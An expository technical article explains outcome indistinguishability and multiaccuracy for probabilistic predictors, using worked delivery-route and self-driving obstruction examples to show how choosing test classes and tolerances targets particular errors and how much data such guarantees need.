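# Choosing Which Errors a Predictor Is Tested On: Targeted Accuracy Guarantees When Overall Accuracy Is Out of Reach

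## How a test measures a predictor's errors

A predictor is a function that takes a case and returns the probability of some outcome, such as a cancer patient surviving for five years or a borrower repaying a loan. Researchers usually judge a predictor by its average error over all cases. Since 2020 they have also had a more selective method, in which they fix a collection of tests in advance and check whether any of them can distinguish the actual outcomes from outcomes generated at random from the predictor's probabilities. Errors that no test detects do not count, so whoever chooses the tests chooses which errors matter. A predictor with a mediocre average error can therefore still have a firm guarantee about one kind of error.

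Both methods compare the probability p(x) that the predictor gives in case x with the true probability p*(x) of the outcome in that case. The function p* is the target predictor. The average error, called the l1 error in the technical literature, is E|p(x) − p*(x)|, where E is the average over all cases in the population.

Suppose a delivery firm predicts which parcels will arrive late, and sends a quarter of its parcels along each of four routes.

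| Route | True probability of lateness, p* | Predicted probability, p | Gap, p − p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average error is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0)/4 = 0.1.

In real applications nobody can write down the column of true probabilities. Gopalan and Hu (2025) start their survey, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, from the difficulty that p* can be observed only through yes-or-no outcomes. With four routes and plenty of parcels, one could estimate the probabilities by counting. But Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, the paper that introduced the selective method, point out that modern data often describe each case so richly (a patient's genome, a borrower's browsing history) that no two cases are alike, which leaves nothing to count.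 Outcomes alone could not even settle whether the world is fully determined, with every true probability 0 or 1, but the method works either way.

### Tests and their advantage

A test, or distinguisher, takes a case together with an outcome and either accepts or rejects the pair, possibly tossing coins to decide. Suppose one test is run on two streams of pairs, with the cases in both drawn from the same population. Each case in the real stream comes with the outcome that actually happened, while each case in the simulated stream comes with the result of a biased coin that lands on "late" with probability p(x). The test's distinguishing advantage is the absolute difference between its acceptance rates on the two streams.

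One test accepts a pair when the parcel went north and arrived late. It accepts with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 on the real stream and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on the simulated stream, so its advantage is 0.05.

A predictor passes when a distinguisher accepts simulated pairs about as often as real ones, whatever the rate. Accepting simulated pairs more often than real ones reveals an error, just as accepting them less often does. "Accept" therefore doesn't signal approval, unlike passing a "test" in the older literature on forecasting. There, as Dwork and colleagues explain, a test is an examination that the forecaster hopes to pass, and a higher chance of passing is always better.

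A test class is the set of tests the predictor must pass. The maximum distinguishing advantage, or MDA, is the largest advantage any test in the class achieves. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) measures a predictor's quality by its MDA instead of its average error. A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability for the class if its MDA is at most ε, a tolerance set by whoever sets up the tests. The original definition focuses on yes-or-no outcomes, and *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for numerical, multiclass and vector-valued outcomes.

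The idea comes from cryptography. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced computational indistinguishability to define secure encryption, and Andrew Yao then used it to define pseudorandomness (Goldwasser, 2002, *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*). Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient procedure accepts strings from one noticeably more often than strings from the other. Dwork and her co-authors applied this idea to predictors. However, the most basic form of their definition coincides with a condition in a 2009 complexity theory theorem by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, as Dwork and Tankala (2025) note in *Supersimulators*.

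### From a test to a weight

Some versions of the method let a test use the prediction, or even the predictor's code. The basic kind of test uses only the case and the outcome, and its algebra is simple.

Let a1(x) be the probability that the test accepts case x when the outcome is 1 (it occurs), and a0(x) the probability that it accepts the same case when the outcome is 0. Hu and colleagues define the weight of the test at x as the difference:

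f(x) = a1(x) − a0(x).

Both terms are probabilities, so f(x) lies between −1 and 1. Now fix a case x and suppose its outcome occurs with probability q. The test accepts with probability

q·a1(x) + (1 − q)·a0(x) = a0(x) + q·f(x).

In the simulated stream q equals p(x), and in the real stream it equals p*(x). Subtract one acceptance probability from the other. The term a0(x) drops out, since it does not depend on q, and what remains is f(x)(p(x) − p*(x)). Averaging over cases is legitimate because both streams use the same population of cases. Hence

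advantage = |E[f(x)(p(x) − p*(x))]|.

So only a test's weight matters. The size of the weight at x determines how much the error at x counts, and its sign determines the direction in which it counts. A test that ignores the outcome has weight 0 everywhere, so it can never detect an error. "Accept if late" has weight 1 everywhere and "accept if on time" has weight −1 everywhere, but they have the same advantage on every predictor.

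Any function f with values between −1 and 1 can also be turned into a test with exactly that weight. Where f(x) is positive, the test accepts the case with probability f(x) if the outcome occurred and rejects it otherwise. Where f(x) is negative, it accepts with probability −f(x) if the outcome did not occur and rejects otherwise. A designer can therefore decide how much each error should count and then construct the test. If the delivery firm cares five times as much about errors on the northern route as on the southern one, it can accept every late northern parcel and accept each late southern parcel with probability 0.2. The advantage is then |0.25 × 1 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.2| = 0.04.

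Many useful tests have weight 1 on some region of cases and 0 elsewhere. The advantage of such a test is the region's share of the population times the size of the average gap inside it. An advantage of 0.05 on the northern route, which carries a quarter of the parcels, means an average gap there of 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Small regions need a small tolerance. If a route carried one parcel in a thousand, the advantage of its test could not exceed 0.001, so passing at a tolerance of 0.01 would guarantee nothing about that route.

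The formula contains p*, which nobody observes, but anyone with labelled examples can still estimate a test's advantage. Let o be the outcome, 1 or 0. At any given x the expected value of o is p*(x), so replacing p*(x) with o leaves the average unchanged. The estimate is therefore the absolute value of the average of f(x)(p(x) − o) over the examples. The same substitution doesn't work for average error, which takes the absolute value in each case before averaging. For example, if p and p* both equal 0.5 everywhere, the average error is 0, but |p(x) − o| is 0.5 in every case. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) applies the idea to classifiers whose internals are hidden. It trains a distinguisher on held-out data and checks how well the distinguisher separates real labels from predicted ones.

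### From checking nothing to checking everything

The MDA never exceeds the average error. To see this, take any test and move the absolute value inside the average, which can only make the quantity larger, then use the fact that |f(x)| is at most 1:

|E[f(x)(p(x) − p*(x))]| ≤ E[|f(x)|·|p(x) − p*(x)|] ≤ E|p(x) − p*(x)|.

This holds for every test, and so for the best one in any class.

When the class contains every possible test, the MDA equals the average error. Hu and colleagues prove this with a single test, whose weight is 1 wherever p(x) is at least p*(x) and −1 everywhere else. The product f(x)(p(x) − p*(x)) then always equals |p(x) − p*(x)|, whose average is the average error. For the parcels, the test only needs to accept late southern parcels and punctual northern ones, because the other routes have no gap. It accepts 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125 of real pairs and 0.25 × 0.5 +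 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.225 of simulated ones. The difference is 0.1, which equals the average error.

At the opposite extreme, a class whose only member rejects everything gives every predictor an MDA of 0. Real test classes lie in between, and adding a test can raise the MDA but never lower it. Even ordinary-looking classes can be close to the most demanding. Dwork and colleagues consider one test for each subset of the population, which accepts when the case is in the subset and the outcome occurs. These tests never use a negative weight, but together they still force p close to p*. The overestimates and the underestimates add up to the average error, so the larger of the two is at least half of it, and some subset contains exactly the cases that produce that larger part. The parcels are the worst case, where the best subset test has an advantage of 0.05, half the average error.

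The number of tests in a class is a poor guide to how much of a predictor's error they measure. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the population splits into two equal halves. In one half, everyone already knows that the outcome never occurs, so every candidate predictor gives 0 there. In the other half, the probabilities could be anything. The class of all tests confined to the uncertain half measures every error that a candidate could make. The class of all tests confined to the settled half has the same size and complexity, by any measure that depends only on the tests, but it measures no errors.

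Estimation is a large part of the reason not to allow every test. Suppose all the cases in a sample are different. One possible test gives weight 1 to each sampled case where the outcome did not occur and −1 to each where it did. On that sample its estimated advantage is the average of |p(x) − o|, which is 0.5 for a predictor that says 0.5 everywhere, even if 0.5 is exactly right, because the test's weights were matched to the sampled outcomes. Gopalan and Hu describe a related difficulty for tests that use the prediction and the outcome. If every bounded test is allowed, the number of examples needed to estimate the maximum can grow with the square root of the number of possible cases.

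### The truth always passes, but errors can cancel

If p equals p*, the gap p(x) − p*(x) is 0 in every case, so the advantage is 0 whatever the weight. On a finite sample, chance will push the estimated advantage a little above 0, which is one reason to have a tolerance. A careless choice of tests can miss errors, but it cannot rule out the target p*. People with different concerns can therefore pool their tests without making them impossible to satisfy together, because at least p* passes them all.

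Many reasonable-sounding requirements lack this property. Dwork and colleagues mention fairness rules that demand parity between groups, which the true probabilities may violate. A rule that northern and southern parcels must receive the same average prediction would reject the target predictor, which predicts 0.8 and 0.3 for the two routes. A test with weight 1 on the northern route and −1 on the southern one instead measures how far the predicted difference between the routes, 0.1, is from the real difference, 0.5. Multiplying the gap of 0.4 by the quarter share gives an advantage of 0.1.

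The method's weakness is that the formula averages signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates can offset each other within the region a test weights. For example, the test that accepts every late parcel has weight 1 on all four routes. It accepts 45% of both the real and simulated streams, because the shortfall on the northern route equals the excess on the southern one. Its advantage is therefore 0, even though the predictor's average absolute error is 0.1.

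Errors can even cancel completely. Gopalan and Hu use a population of two equally common cases, where the outcome never occurs in the first and always occurs in the second, and a predictor that gives 1/2 to both. The average error is 1/2, about as bad as uninformed guessing, yet any test that weights the two cases equally has no advantage. A test confined to the second case has an advantage of 1/4, and a test with opposite weights on the two recovers the full 1/2. Cancellation therefore depends on the test class as much as on the predictor. Adding tests that separate cases whose errors have opposite signs prevents it, but this requires some idea of where those cases are.

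*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes the limitation geometrically. If every test in a class has zero advantage, each weight function is orthogonal to the error p − p*, meaning that their product averages to zero. The same then holds for any weighted sum of those functions. For example, a predictor that passes the northern test and the southern test exactly also gets the difference between the two routes right. But p and p* may differ by any amount in ways that such sums can't express. Fairness researchers call the zero-advantage condition multiaccuracy when the tests stand for groups of people, and Casacuberta and her co-authors find it "rather weak" by itself.

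Sometimes no available test can keep the errors from cancelling. Dwork and colleagues imagine that the outcome is certain for half the population and impossible for the rest, but no efficient procedure can determine which half a person belongs to much better than chance. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is then off by 1/2 in every case, but its MDA over all efficient tests is almost 0. Nobody with limited computing power could show from the outcomes that it is wrong.

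## A road-obstruction detector that cannot be made accurate overall

Limited data, like limited computing power, can make accurate prediction impossible. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car whose image classifier must decide whether something is obstructing the road. The classifier should almost never miss an obstruction, but suppose the available data allow an error rate no lower than about 1%. Important obstructions may appear in fewer than 1% of images, so a classifier with that error rate could miss every one of them. Failing to recognise leaves also adds as much to the error rate as failing to recognise a parked vehicle.

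Training for overall accuracy can even concentrate errors on the rare cases. Tosh and Hsu (2021) give an example from medical imaging in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. Some aggressive lung cancers are less common than other types, so a learning algorithm may reach its best overall accuracy with a classifier that makes most of its mistakes on the aggressive ones.

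### Two ways of choosing the tests

Hu and colleagues propose judging the car's predictor by its MDA on a suitable class of tests, and they describe two ways to choose the class. The more direct way is for the designer to include a test for the serious case, which accepts when the image contains a large obstruction and the outcome is 1. Its weight is 1 on images with large obstructions and 0 on all others, so errors about leaves don't affect it.

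The other way is to admit every test that a small circuit can compute. A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates, and its size, the number of gates, is a standard measure of a computation's complexity. This choice assumes that recognising a large obstruction takes fewer gates than recognising a minor one, such as a small branch or a plastic bag. If so, a well-chosen size limit admits the tests for large obstructions and excludes the tests for minor ones. A predictor that passes the admitted tests will then avoid serious errors, such as missing a pedestrian crossing the street, even if its overall accuracy is poor.

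This use of a complexity limit comes from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed protecting every sufficiently large group of people that a computation of bounded complexity can identify. Nobody has to list the groups, so the protection extends to groups that nobody has thought of. On the road, the guarantee can likewise cover obstructions the designer didn't foresee, such as a fallen lamp post. However, the size limit doesn't separate important groups of images from unimportant ones. A small circuit can measure an image's brightness, so the predictor must also be right on average about bright images, whether or not anyone cares about them.

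Naming the serious case requires more foresight, but the case doesn't have to be simple. Human annotators can mark the large obstructions in a set of images, and the test can use their marks.

Hu and colleagues conclude that, if the class is chosen well, a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and an MDA of 0.01 can be preferable to one with 0.1 for both.

### Four predictors on a toy road

Suppose that 90% of images show a clear road, 9% show harmless debris and 1% show a large obstruction. The outcome is 1 when anything is on the road, so the target predictor gives 0 to clear roads and 1 to everything else. Predictor A is right about clear roads and debris but misses every large obstruction. Predictor B gives debris a probability of one half and is otherwise right. A third predictor gives 1 to every image.

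| Predictor | Clear road (90%) | Debris (9%) | Large obstruction (1%) | Average error | Advantage of the large-obstruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Constant alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

A's average error is less than a quarter of B's. But a car that relied on A would get no warning of a parked vehicle, and B does better than A on the large-obstruction test. Errors cannot cancel within this test's region, because the outcome there is always 1 and any error must be an underestimate.

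The constant alarm also has an advantage of 0 on this test, although a car that braked at every image would be useless. The designer therefore needs at least one more test, which accepts when the road is clear and the outcome is 1. This test never accepts a real pair, but it accepts 90% of the constant alarm's simulated pairs, so the constant alarm has an advantage of 0.9 on it. B has an advantage of 0 on both tests.

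B may still fail if the class contains every small circuit. B gives probability 0.5 to debris and nothing else, so anyone who can compute B's predictions can identify the debris. If B is simple enough, the class includes a test that accepts when B's prediction would be 0.5 and the outcome is 1. That test's advantage is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, which equals B's entire average error.

Suppose that small circuits can't separate debris from clear road any better than chance, as the belief about complexity requires. A fourth predictor, C, could give 1 to large obstructions and 1/11 to everything else, because debris makes up one eleventh of the remaining images. Its average error is 0.9 × 1/11 + 0.09 × 10/11, or about 0.16. But its overestimates on clear roads balance its underestimates on debris, and no small circuit can separate the two, so its MDA is close to 0. Like the preferable predictor in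 Hu and colleagues' comparison, C has poor overall accuracy but no error that a simple test could detect.

### Why rare errors barely register

Although A does as badly as possible on large obstructions, the large-obstruction test has an advantage of only 0.01 on it. The definitions imply that the test's advantage cannot exceed the region's share of the population, so A passes at a tolerance of 0.01.

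Hu and colleagues write that a predictor which significantly underestimates the probability of serious obstructions would have a high MDA. But that MDA is high only relative to how common those obstructions are. They compare an MDA of 0.01 with one of 0.1. Suppose both come from a test on a single serious region. If the region covers 20% of cases, the average gaps inside it are 5% and 50%, and the predictor with the lower MDA is clearly safer there. If the region covers 1% of cases, that predictor may miss all of them, and an MDA of 0.1 is impossible.

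The remedy is to choose the largest acceptable gap inside the region first, then calculate the tolerance from it. Dwork and colleagues prove that a tolerance of α × γ limits the average gap to α in every group whose share of the population is at least γ. Limiting the average miss on large obstructions to 5% requires a tolerance of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Dwork and colleagues also show that a worthless predictor can pass the tests if the tolerance ignores the size of the region tested. Suppose each test covers only the cases that receive one particular predicted value, and the tolerance is 0.01. A predictor that gives each case one of 100 values at random splits the population into regions of about 1% each. No test can then have an advantage much above 0.01, however wrong the predictions are. They therefore measure a prediction's error relative to the size of the region it applies to.

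Applying the tolerance of 0.0005 to every test would be too strict. It would limit the average gap on clear roads to 0.0005/0.9, or less than 0.06%, and we assume in this example that the data can't support such accuracy. The designer can instead set a different tolerance for each test, such as 0.0005 for large obstructions and 0.045 for clear roads, which limits the average gap to 5% in both cases. Keeping 0.0005 for both tests and reducing the weight of the clear-road test to 1/90 has the same effect.

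In one of Tosh and Hsu's results, the permitted excess error in a group shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples from that group. This is a sensible reflection of what the data can support, but it doesn't account for how serious the errors are. In an ordinary sample, clear roads supply 90 times as many examples as large obstructions, so the bound for large obstructions is about nine times as loose. Tightening it requires more examples of large obstructions.

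### How many examples a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a figure for the number of examples. Take a predictor and a test that someone fixed before collecting the data. Each example contributes a value of f(x)(p(x) − o), which lies between −1 and 1, and the average of these values estimates the signed error behind the advantage. With n independent examples, the inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by t or more to 2·exp(−nt²/2). For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, which requires

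n ≥ 2 ln(40)/t² ≈ 7.38/t².

An analyst who ignores the region's rarity will draw ordinary images and need about 29.5 million of them to estimate the advantage to within the tolerance, t = 0.0005. An analyst who draws only images with large obstructions can estimate the average gap among them directly, to within t = 0.05, with about 2,950. If those images have to come from ordinary driving, where one image in a hundred qualifies, the analyst must go through about 295,000 to find them. In each case, an estimate of exactly 0 would show with 95% confidence that the average miss is no more than 5%. If the estimate were above 0, the analyst would need more examples.

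The difference between 29.5 million and 295,000 comes from the analysis, since both analysts draw the same kind of images. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values, so it allows for every image contributing a value far from 0, although 99% contribute exactly 0. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and it shows that about 300,000 ordinary images are enough without separate treatment of the region.

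The same contrast appears in learning a predictor rather than checking one. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies predictors that must do nearly as well on every group as the best available model for that group. A general algorithm can protect groups that make up a share γ of cases by tightening its overall tolerance, but the data it needs grow as 1/γ². If each case belongs to a limited number of groups, and those groups can be listed, another algorithm needs data that grow only as 1/γ. For a share of 1%, these factors are 10,000 and 100, the same as the ratios of 29.5 million and 295,000 to 2,950.

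If the outcome is certain, testing a flawless detector takes far fewer examples. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 to each of 59 randomly drawn large obstructions. If it gave less than 1 to more than 5% of all large obstructions, the chance of 59 such results would be below 0.95⁵⁹, which is under 5%. So 59 examples, found in about 5,900 ordinary images, can provide the same guarantee. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar saving for learning. When some classifier in the available collection is perfect on each group, the error in a group falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples from it, rather than to the square root of that number.

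Rejecting A takes even fewer examples, because two large obstructions drawn at random are enough to show that it fails. A predictor that gave 0 to no more than 5% of large obstructions would have at most a 0.25% chance of giving 0 to both.

The other remedy for rarity is to oversample the region by collecting more images of large obstructions. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) summarises the theory for learning one predictor that works on k sources of data, when a perfect predictor exists. If d measures the complexity of the available predictors and ε is the permitted error, a learner that can choose which source to sample next needs about (d + k)/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A learner without that choice needs at least about dk/ε. With two sources, such as ordinary roads and roads with large obstructions, the saving is at most about half. With 20 kinds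 of serious obstruction and a complexity of 1,000, the two figures are 1,020/ε and 20,000/ε.

Oversampling is valid only if the extra images resemble the large obstructions the car will meet, and staged scenes or images from another country may not. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) took a pedestrian detector trained on German roads and ran it on 350 images of streets in Lagos, where its accuracy score fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The two sets of images differ in camera and labelling as well as location, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these, but a guarantee based on the German images would not have held for the Lagos ones.

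### Are serious obstructions simpler to recognise?

The small-circuit class also depends on the belief that serious obstructions are simpler to recognise than trivial ones. There is some support for this when a serious obstruction takes up a large part of the image, as a parked lorry just ahead of the car does. *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports the average precision, a score out of 100, of object detectors of several sizes on a standard collection of photographs. A detector with about 10 million parameters scores 70.3 on large objects, while one with 50 million scores only 39.2 on small objects. If the number of parameters is a rough guide to complexity, much simpler detectors can recognise large objects.

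But "large" here means covering a large area of the image. A distant pedestrian may cover less of it than a plastic bag near the camera. Small debris can also be dangerous, although the toy road assumed it was harmless. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that lost cargo and road debris are often critical to safety, and criticises a benchmark that discards predicted regions below 50 pixels. A complexity limit that excluded tests for small objects would have the same flaw.

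Partly hidden pedestrians are a clearer counterexample, since they are both important and hard to recognise. On a test set of German street scenes, Onyenweaku and colleagues' detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of those in full view. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) finds that miss rates rise significantly when any of a pedestrian's joints is hidden, and that detectors do worst when the lower body is hidden, as it typically is when someone stands behind a parked car. Pedestrians whose legs are aligned, many of whom may be waiting at a crossing, are also harder to detect than those in mid-stride.

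A simple test for pedestrians in general would average the errors on hidden pedestrians with those on everyone else. If one pedestrian in ten were largely hidden, miss rates of 27% for hidden pedestrians and 3% for the rest would average 5.4%. A predictor could therefore come close to a 5% limit on pedestrians as a whole while missing more than a quarter of those who might step out from behind a car. If every circuit that recognises hidden pedestrians exceeds the size limit, the class contains no test that isolates those pedestrians.

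A designer who knows about this weakness can specify the difficult case directly. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts missed pedestrians into categories, including separate ones for people hidden behind objects, behind other pedestrians, or behind both. Each category could be the region of a test with its own tolerance, but there may be too few examples. Onyenweaku and colleagues' test set contained 709 annotated pedestrians, hidden or not, less than a quarter of the 2,950 that Hoeffding's inequality requires for one region.

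Whether a case is simple to recognise also depends on the information a test receives. Onyenweaku and colleagues detect hidden pedestrians by multiplying the height of the box around the person by the distance to the nearest surface inside that box. A low product suggests that something is standing in front of the person. When a heavily hidden pedestrian is compared with a visible one, the hidden one has the lower product about 91% of the time. A circuit that received these two numbers would need very few gates, whereas one that started from the raw image would first have to find the person and estimate the distance. When the detector supplies the boxes, the method leaves out every pedestrian the detector missed, and those are the errors the test is supposed to count. With boxes drawn by human annotators around all 709 pedestrians, the product ranked such pairs correctly about 89% of the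 time.

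## How much data a smaller set of tests saves

Suppose the delivery firm has a finished predictor and a list of 100 tests, and wants to estimate the advantage of every test to within 0.01. For each test, Hoeffding's inequality again limits the chance of an error of t or more to 2·exp(−nt²/2). The chance that at least one of the 100 estimates is off by that much is at most the sum of the 100 separate chances (this is the union bound). For 95% confidence the firm therefore needs

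100 × 2·exp(−nt²/2) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ 2 ln(4,000)/t² = 2 × 8.294/0.0001, or about 166,000 examples.

One test would take about 74,000 examples, and 10,000 tests would take about 258,000. Every test can use the same examples, and the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, so each hundredfold increase in tests requires another 92,000 examples.

Because of the logarithm, even an enormous class of tests can require a manageable number of examples. One such class contains every test that a circuit of 1,000 gates can compute from 1,000 bits of input. Each gate applies one of 16 possible operations to two of at most 2,000 signals, so there are at most 16 × 2,000² = 64 million ways to choose each gate and at most (64 million)¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 18,000, and the firm would need about 360 million examples. That is still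 a lot of data, but the amount grows only a little faster than the size limit, so lowering the limit on circuits reduces the data needed almost in proportion.

The union bound gives a much larger sample size for the class of every possible test. Suppose the population contains N distinct cases, and the outcome of one gives no information about another. The estimated advantage is least accurate for some test whose weights are all 1 or −1, and there are 2^N such tests. The logarithm of 2^N is N ln 2, so the bound gives about 13,900 examples per distinct case. For a million distinct cases, that is about 14 billion examples, compared with 166,000 for the list of 100 tests.

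The union bound may overstate how many examples are needed to check a given predictor, but it scales correctly for learning one. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) consider R equally likely cases whose true probabilities are a known baseline plus or minus a small offset η, with the signs hidden. Each example gives information about only one sign, and they prove that recovering 80% of the signs takes at least on the order of R/η² examples. A predictor with an average error of η/5 would reveal that many signs, because every prediction on the wrong side of its baseline is off by at least η, so at most a fifth of them can be on the wrong side. Passing every test at tolerance ε requires an average error of at most ε, so learning a predictor that passes takes on the order of R/ε² examples.

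### Repairing a predictor one failed test at a time

A learner still has to find a predictor that passes the tests. The standard procedure is multiaccuracy boost, which came out of fairness research by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou. The version below is the one Hu and colleagues analyse, with one small simplification.

1. Set p(x) = 1/2 for every case.
2. Take a fresh batch of labelled examples and estimate the average of f(x)(o − p(x)) for every test's weight function f.
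3. If no estimate is as large as 3ε/5 in either direction, stop and return p.
4. Otherwise pick a test that exceeds this limit. Add (ε/5)·f(x) to every prediction if its estimate is positive, and subtract it if the estimate is negative.
5. Clip any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then go back to step 2.

The limit of 3ε/5 leaves room for sampling error. If every estimate is within 2ε/5 of the true value, any test that triggers a shift has a true advantage of at least ε/5, and every test's true advantage is below ε when the procedure stops.

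It has to stop, because each shift brings p closer to p* in squared distance, E(p − p*)². Write s for the step ε/5, and take a test with E[f(p* − p)] ≥ s. (If the average is negative, use −f.) Expanding the square gives

E(p* − p)² − E(p* − p − sf)² = 2s·E[f(p* − p)] − s²·E[f²] ≥ 2s² − s² = ε²/25.

The inequality uses the size of the advantage in the first term and |f| ≤ 1 in the second. Clipping cannot undo the gain, since p* itself lies between 0 and 1. A predictor that gives 1/2 everywhere starts at a squared distance of at most 1/4, so there can be at most (1/4)/(ε²/25) = 25/(4ε²) shifts. (Hu and colleagues start from the cruder bound of 1 and allow 25/ε² rounds in their proof.)

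This example applies the procedure to the four parcel routes, with one test per route and a tolerance of 0.05. For simplicity, the estimates are perfect. Each shift moves one route's prediction by 0.01.

| Route | True probability | Starting prediction | Shifts | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.8 | 0.5 | 19 up | 0.69 |
| East | 0.6 | 0.5 | none | 0.50 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9 down | 0.41 |
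| West | 0.1 | 0.5 | 29 down | 0.21 |

The bound is 2,500 shifts, but the procedure stops after 57. By then, the largest remaining advantage is 0.25 × 0.11 = 0.0275, and the squared distance has fallen from 0.075 to about 0.012.

The bound on the number of shifts doesn't depend on the number of tests or the complexity of p*. The final predictor is 1/2 plus a limited number of small multiples of weight functions, with clipping along the way. Dwork and colleagues can therefore guarantee that, when circuits of size s compute the tests, some circuit of size on the order of s/ε² computes a predictor that passes them, however complicated p* is.

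The progress argument also works from any other starting predictor, so a firm can start with the one it already has, and the repairs will never increase its squared error, E(p − p*)². They will also never increase the squared error against actual outcomes, E(p − o)², which is larger by E[p*(1 − p*)], an amount that doesn't depend on the predictor. So a targeted guarantee need not reduce overall accuracy, if accuracy is measured by squared error.

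The average error can get worse even as the squared distance falls. Suppose the true probability is 0.4 for 90% of parcels and 0.9 for the rest, and the firm predicts 0.4 for all of them. The average error is 0.05. If the only test accepts every late parcel and the tolerance is again 0.05, the procedure raises every prediction by 0.01 three times. The squared distance falls from 0.025 to 0.0229, but the average error rises to 0.074 because the predictions for 90% of parcels, which were exact, are now off by 0.03.

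The procedure's weakness is the amount of data it needs. Every round needs a fresh batch, because the current predictor depends on the earlier examples and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a predictor fixed before the data arrived. With 100 tests and a tolerance of 0.01, the procedure may make as many as 62,500 shifts, and keeping every estimate accurate to within 0.004 would take about 2.4 million examples per round, or about 150 billion in total. Most runs would stop far sooner, as the one in the parcel example did, but the worst case grows as 1/ε⁴, the same rate as Dwork and colleagues' original bound.

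### Test classes that nobody can list

The union bound gives no useful bound for an infinite class, but some infinite classes are simple. One example has a test for every weight w, and each test accepts a parcel if it arrived late and weighs less than w. Hu and colleagues measure the complexity of such classes by their fat-shattering dimension, which Kearns and Schapire introduced in the 1990s for classes of predictors.

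A class of tests γ-shatters a set of cases if we can fix a reference level for each case so that, for every way of labelling the cases "high" or "low", some test in the class gives each high case a weight at least γ above its level and each low case a weight at least γ below its level. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters.

A list of 100 tests has a dimension of at most 6, because shattering seven cases takes 128 tests, one for each pattern of included and excluded cases. The class of weight limits is infinite but has a dimension of only 1, because no limit includes the heavier of two parcels and leaves out the lighter one. The class of every possible test shatters the whole population, so its dimension is the number of distinct cases.

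Hu and colleagues prove that this dimension governs the data cost when the learner knows nothing about the distribution of cases and any predictor could be the target. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs at least

fat(12ε)/8 + log₂(1 − δ)

examples, where fat(γ) is the dimension at scale γ. Up to a constant factor,

(1/ε⁴)·(fat(ε/25)·log²(2/ε) + log(2/δ))

examples are enough. The upper bound comes from multiaccuracy boost, with a theorem about fat-shattering in place of the union bound to guarantee that one batch estimates every test well. The two bounds are far apart in their dependence on ε, so they say little about the exact number of examples for a given tolerance. But they settle which classes are learnable at all. The parcel-weight tests need a number of examples that doesn't depend on how many different parcels there are. With every test allowed and a million distinct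 cases, the lower bound is already 125,000 at any tolerance up to 1/12, and if there are infinitely many cases no amount of data is enough.

The proof of the lower bound uses averages of tests. Suppose the class 12ε-shatters k cases, and only those cases occur, equally often. Hu and colleagues show that weighted averages of the tests and their negatives then include every weight function with values between −12ε and 12ε. One of these equals 12ε wherever p is too high and −12ε wherever it is too low, so its advantage is 12ε times the average error. An average of tests can't have a larger advantage than the best test in it, so if the MDA is at most ε, the average error on these cases is at most 1/12. To get the error that low, the learner must find out something about most of the k unrelated probabilities.

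### When the distribution of cases is known

A firm with years of delivery records may know well which parcels it carries, even if it has few records of lateness. It may also be able to limit the target to a class of candidate predictors. Hu and colleagues characterise how much data is needed in this setting in terms of covering numbers.

Two tests are interchangeable to within a given margin if their weight functions f and g give averages E[f(x)p(x)] and E[g(x)p(x)] that differ by at most that margin for every candidate p. The covering number of the test class is the smallest number of representatives such that every test is interchangeable with one of them. The learner chooses these representatives, estimates E[f(x)p*(x)] for each by averaging f(x)·o over the examples, and returns the candidate whose averages, which it can calculate exactly, come closest to the estimates. The target p*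 is one of the candidates, so a close match exists. If M is the covering number at margin ε/4, the learner uses on the order of (log M + log(2/δ))/ε² examples.

With 100 tests, the firm doesn't need a covering. It can estimate all 100 averages to within 0.005 from about 664,000 examples, which is four times the earlier 166,000 but far fewer than the 150 billion that multiaccuracy boost might use. Any predictor that matches every estimate to within another 0.005 has an MDA of at most 0.01, although finding one could take a great deal of computation.

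Hu and colleagues show that a more obvious method can fail. This method reduces the number of candidates instead of the number of tests, then chooses the candidate with the smallest worst advantage on the sample. If the class of tests is rich enough, some test will fit the noise in a small sample by chance, so the worst advantage is a poor measure of the candidate's quality.

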